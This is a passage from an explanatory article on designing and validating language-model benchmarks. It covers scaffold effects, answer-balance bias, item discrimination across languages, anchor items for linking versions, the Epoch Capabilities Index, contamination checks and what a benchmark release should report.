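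Other measures also account for difficulty. Yuan and colleagues, who built BenchMaker, use the average error rate on the hardest part of a benchmark. *The Measure of All Measures* defines hardness, separability and diversity, and adds a leaderboard index that rewards models for solving hard items. An error rate measures hardness only if the answer keys are correct.

### Separating models for the wrong reason

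A high separability figure shows that scores differ reliably. The difference may still come from something other than the skill of interest.

Scores can differ because of the software around the model. On SWE-bench, a submission combines a model with a scaffold, the program that gives it tools and controls its steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks depending on the scaffold, a range of 29.8 points, while the top thirty submissions span 8.8 points. The ranking of scaffolds also changed from one model to another, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each scaffold can't correct for its effect. Builders who want to compare models should run them all with the same scaffold, and buyers should test the combination they plan to use.

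Whole runs can also be lucky or unlucky. The paired test allows for chance on each item but not for a fault that affects many items at once, such as a slow server. In five cases where teams submitted the same model and scaffold more than once, the results differed by a median of 27 tasks. That is far more than the gap between neighbours, though part of the difference probably came from changes to the scaffolds between submissions.

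Answer format can also create differences between models' scores. Luo and colleagues examined 250 yes-or-no questions about who is lying. One model correctly answered all 122 questions whose answer was "yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "no", and another did the reverse. Their scores of 48.8% and 51.2% are what models would get by always answering "yes" or always answering "no". If 80% of the correct answers had been "yes", the same behaviour would have produced scores of 80% and 20%, and the test would have appeared to separate the two models very well.

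Correcting the scores afterwards is risky. Luo and colleagues estimated how much of each model's score came from a tendency to do better on particular answers. Removing this moved one Phi model from 396th to 814th of 1,348 and a DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. But in a separate trial with 17 models, a similar adjustment lowered the ranking's correlation with one based on the full text of the answers, from 0.98 to 0.88. It is safer to balance the answers when writing the items and to report accuracy for each answer separately.

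### Differences between model families

An item can favour one model family, perhaps because its developer trained on similar text. To look for such items, a builder can compare models from different families with about the same total score. Suppose nine of ten models from one family pass an item, but only three of ten equally strong models from other families do. If all the models were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time, or on about ten items in a set of 500. Related models are also not independent, so the builder should treat flagged items as candidates for rereading.

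Test makers call this effect differential item functioning. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) look for it in translated benchmarks by testing whether an item becomes harder or easier in translation, after allowing for the overall difficulty of the language. They limit the expected share of false alarms among flagged items to 5%, and trace much of the instability between languages to particular items.

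### High discrimination that doesn't last

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also checked whether items that discriminate well among some models do so among others. They split their models randomly into halves, estimated each item's discrimination in each half and picked the 25 items with the highest estimates in the first half. In the second half, these items kept on average only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests.

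The loss occurs because an item that happens to divide a small panel perfectly gets an extremely high discrimination estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reduced the problem by assuming in advance that extreme values are unlikely, which raised the shares to 68% and 76%. Even then, the selected items looked about a third to a half better in the first half than in the second. A builder with ten models should expect larger losses and recalculate discrimination on held-out models before reporting it.

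Discrimination is even less dependable across languages. Dhar and colleagues had 102 language models answer the same school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They measured how closely the item rankings from each language agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 11 random rankings would average about 0.09. Agreement was about 0.53 for difficulty and only 0.18 for discrimination. Within a language, estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well, so estimation noise doesn't explain the low agreement on discrimination.

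An item that separates models sharply in English may barely separate them in Swahili, so builders of translated sets need to calibrate items in each language. When Dhar and colleagues halved the mathematics benchmark, selecting items by difficulty alone preserved the ranking of held-out models slightly better than selecting by both difficulty and discrimination, with correlations of 0.972 and 0.953.

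### What a single score hides

Luo and colleagues' Phi and DeepSeek models answered almost the same number of items correctly (3,253 and 3,239 of 5,761), and the paired test gives a z of 0.3. Yet on 2,158 items, only one of the two models was right. Phi scored 92.0% on adjective-order questions, where DeepSeek scored 56.0%, but only 21.6% on geometric shapes, where DeepSeek scored 55.6%.

Strength in one skill can even predict weakness in another. In the safety data, models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). A combined score would partly cancel the two results, so a model that refuses nearly everything could tie with one that refuses almost nothing. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models across the eight benchmarks, and three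 factors explained 77%.

Rankings also depend on the mix of items. SWE-bench Verified draws unequal numbers of tasks from 12 software projects. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) recalculates the scores with equal weight for each project. Among the 45 pairs of submissions in the top ten, the score gap changed by at least one point for 38 pairs and by at least five points for seven, and a different submission came first. Neither ranking is more correct in general. A builder has to choose weights that match the intended use, and reporting a score for each topic lets readers apply their own weights.

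### Evidence from outside the set

A new set should broadly agree with other good tests of the same skill, but ordinary rank correlation is a weak check of this. In the 2024 results, MT-Bench could separate few of the models, yet its rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena was 89.9%, close to Arena-Hard's 93.2%.

Li, Chiang and colleagues therefore also measure agreement with confidence. A pair of models counts as 1 if the test and the human votes separate it in the same order, −1 if they separate it in opposite orders, and 0 if either can't separate it. Arena-Hard scored 90.9% and MT-Bench 26.6%. Arena-Hard's figure can't be an average over all pairs, because the human votes separated only 85.8% of them, but the contrast between the two tests is clear. The paper also uses a Brier score, which penalises confident predictions of the wrong winner.

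Agreement with another benchmark doesn't show that either measures useful work. To check that, the builder needs a sample of real tasks. A company with a test about contracts could give ten actual contracts to three models that the test clearly separates, and have lawyers grade the results without knowing which model wrote them. If the test didn't separate the models, no ranking by the lawyers could contradict it.

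Real tasks also show whether the highest-scoring models can do adequate work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a trial of six models on the work of the research organisation Epoch AI. None met its standard for employees, including the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's own capabilities index. The index may still rank models correctly, but ranking first on it doesn't guarantee adequate work.

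### When to retire an item

Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and in the study of 60 benchmarks, age was among the more consistent predictors of saturation. Builders should therefore plan before release how they will replace items.

The share of items on which the target models disagree is a good warning sign. On SWE-bench Verified, it is 94% across all 134 submissions, 33% across the top ten and 7% across the top two. The share is always lower for a smaller group, so the builder should track it for a group of fixed size, such as the ten strongest current models.

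What happens to an item depends on why it no longer separates them:

- If every target model passes it on repeated runs, it can move to the regression suite.
- If every target model fails it and its answer is sound, it can stay in reserve for stronger models.
- If it is broken, the builder should repair or remove it and recalculate all scores that included it.
- If it has leaked, it should no longer count towards the score, even if it still separates models.

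Retiring easy items frees money for new items near the target models' level, though it doesn't itself make the test more precise. A builder can write the new items with the gap-filling method of Sun and colleagues. But a set that tracks progress over many years needs to keep some easy items, or weaker models will all score near zero.

### Linking the old version to the new one

If a model scores 79% on this year's version of a test set and its successor scores 74% on next year's, the successor may be worse or the new items may be harder. Anchor items, which appear in both versions, can distinguish these cases.

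Suppose the builder calibrates the new version with a new, stronger panel whose average ability is again set to zero. Against stronger models, every anchor item looks easier than before:

| Anchor item | Difficulty, old version | Difficulty, new version | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −1.7 | 3.2 |

The first three items dropped in difficulty by about 1.4. Adding 1.4 to every difficulty and ability in the new version puts that version on the old scale. The fourth item dropped by 3.2, which suggests that it has leaked or that developers have trained on similar questions. Keeping it as an anchor would raise the average drop to 1.85 and make every new model look 0.45 units too strong.

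Four anchors are too few in practice. If each difficulty estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the average drop has a standard error of about 0.2 with five anchors and 0.1 with twenty. Anchors should cover the same topics as the whole set, stay private and be hard enough that some new models still fail them. Dhar and colleagues use anchors to put languages on one scale, and they pick the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varies least between languages.

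### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its method, which jointly estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models. The benchmarks are linked by models that have been tested on several of them.

As a simplified example using the Rasch formula, suppose one model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one. The log-odds are 2 and −1, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder. A second model takes only the new benchmark and scores 73%, which has log-odds of 1. It is therefore 2 units stronger than the first model and should score about 98% on the old benchmark.

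The units are arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI defined them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in its newsletter of 11 November 2026, and a week later GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score.

Small gaps on the index mean little. In a table from September, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). Scores also shift over time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in that table but 152 on Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page. New results can change old scores because the method estimates all the values together. Anyone quoting a score should therefore give its date.

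*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95, across 118 model versions, between the index and a measure of overall strength built from different benchmarks. Like any single score, the index hides differences between skills. When GPT-6 Astra took the overall lead with 166, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that it scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Nguyen and Fithian add that the index has no outside unit, such as the human time METR uses, which makes it harder to interpret but allows it to combine very different benchmarks.

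### Fresh questions and the effects of publication

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, a similar test for programming, regularly add new questions to guard against leaks. But new questions don't prevent saturation, since LiveBench's top five models are nearly tied. Regular replacement also makes anchors more important, because the average difficulty can change with every update.

Automatic selection makes it cheaper to update a test set. Li, Chiang and colleagues estimate that rating 200,000 user prompts to select the 500 in Arena-Hard-Auto cost about $500 with GPT-4 Turbo, or $45 with Llama 3 70B, at 2024 prices. New prompts still need the same checks for difficulty and sound answers as the old ones.

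Publishing a test set helps others check it, but also lets its items and solutions enter training data. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which models saw only the description of a software bug and had to name the faulty file. They were right 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on unfamiliar projects. Memorization is a likely reason for the gap, although the projects may also differ in difficulty. Liu and colleagues found no sign that the top ten systems did better on older tasks, but a task's age is only a rough measure of whether models saw it in training.

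A builder can measure the effect by publishing half of the items and keeping a matched half private. Suppose each half has 250 items and models score about the same on both at release. A year later, a new model scores 82% on the public half and 70% on the private one. The 12-point gap is about 3.2 standard errors, so the public score is probably inflated. The private half can eventually leak too, because anyone who tests a model through its developer's servers sends the questions to the developer.

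### What a release should report

- The purpose of the set and the models it should separate.
- The source of the items, and which models wrote, filtered, checked or calibrated them.
- The members of the panel and their families, with a mark beside any that also appear in the ranking.
- The number of items and the number of independent groups, counting rewordings of one question as a single group.
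- The scaffold, tools, reasoning effort, output limit and number of runs for each model.
- The number of missing answers and whether they count as failures.
- The share of neighbouring and of all model pairs that a paired test separates, with the correction for multiple tests.
- Results on held-out models, next to those of a random set of the same size.
- Scores by topic, language and correct answer, and a list of items that favour one family.
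- The estimated share of broken items, with the size of the sample and how reviewers chose it.
- Any comparison with other tests or real work, including results that disagree.
- The version number, the rule for retiring items, the number of anchors and the share of items that are private.
- Each model's result on every item, published after a delay or without the question text where secrecy requires it.
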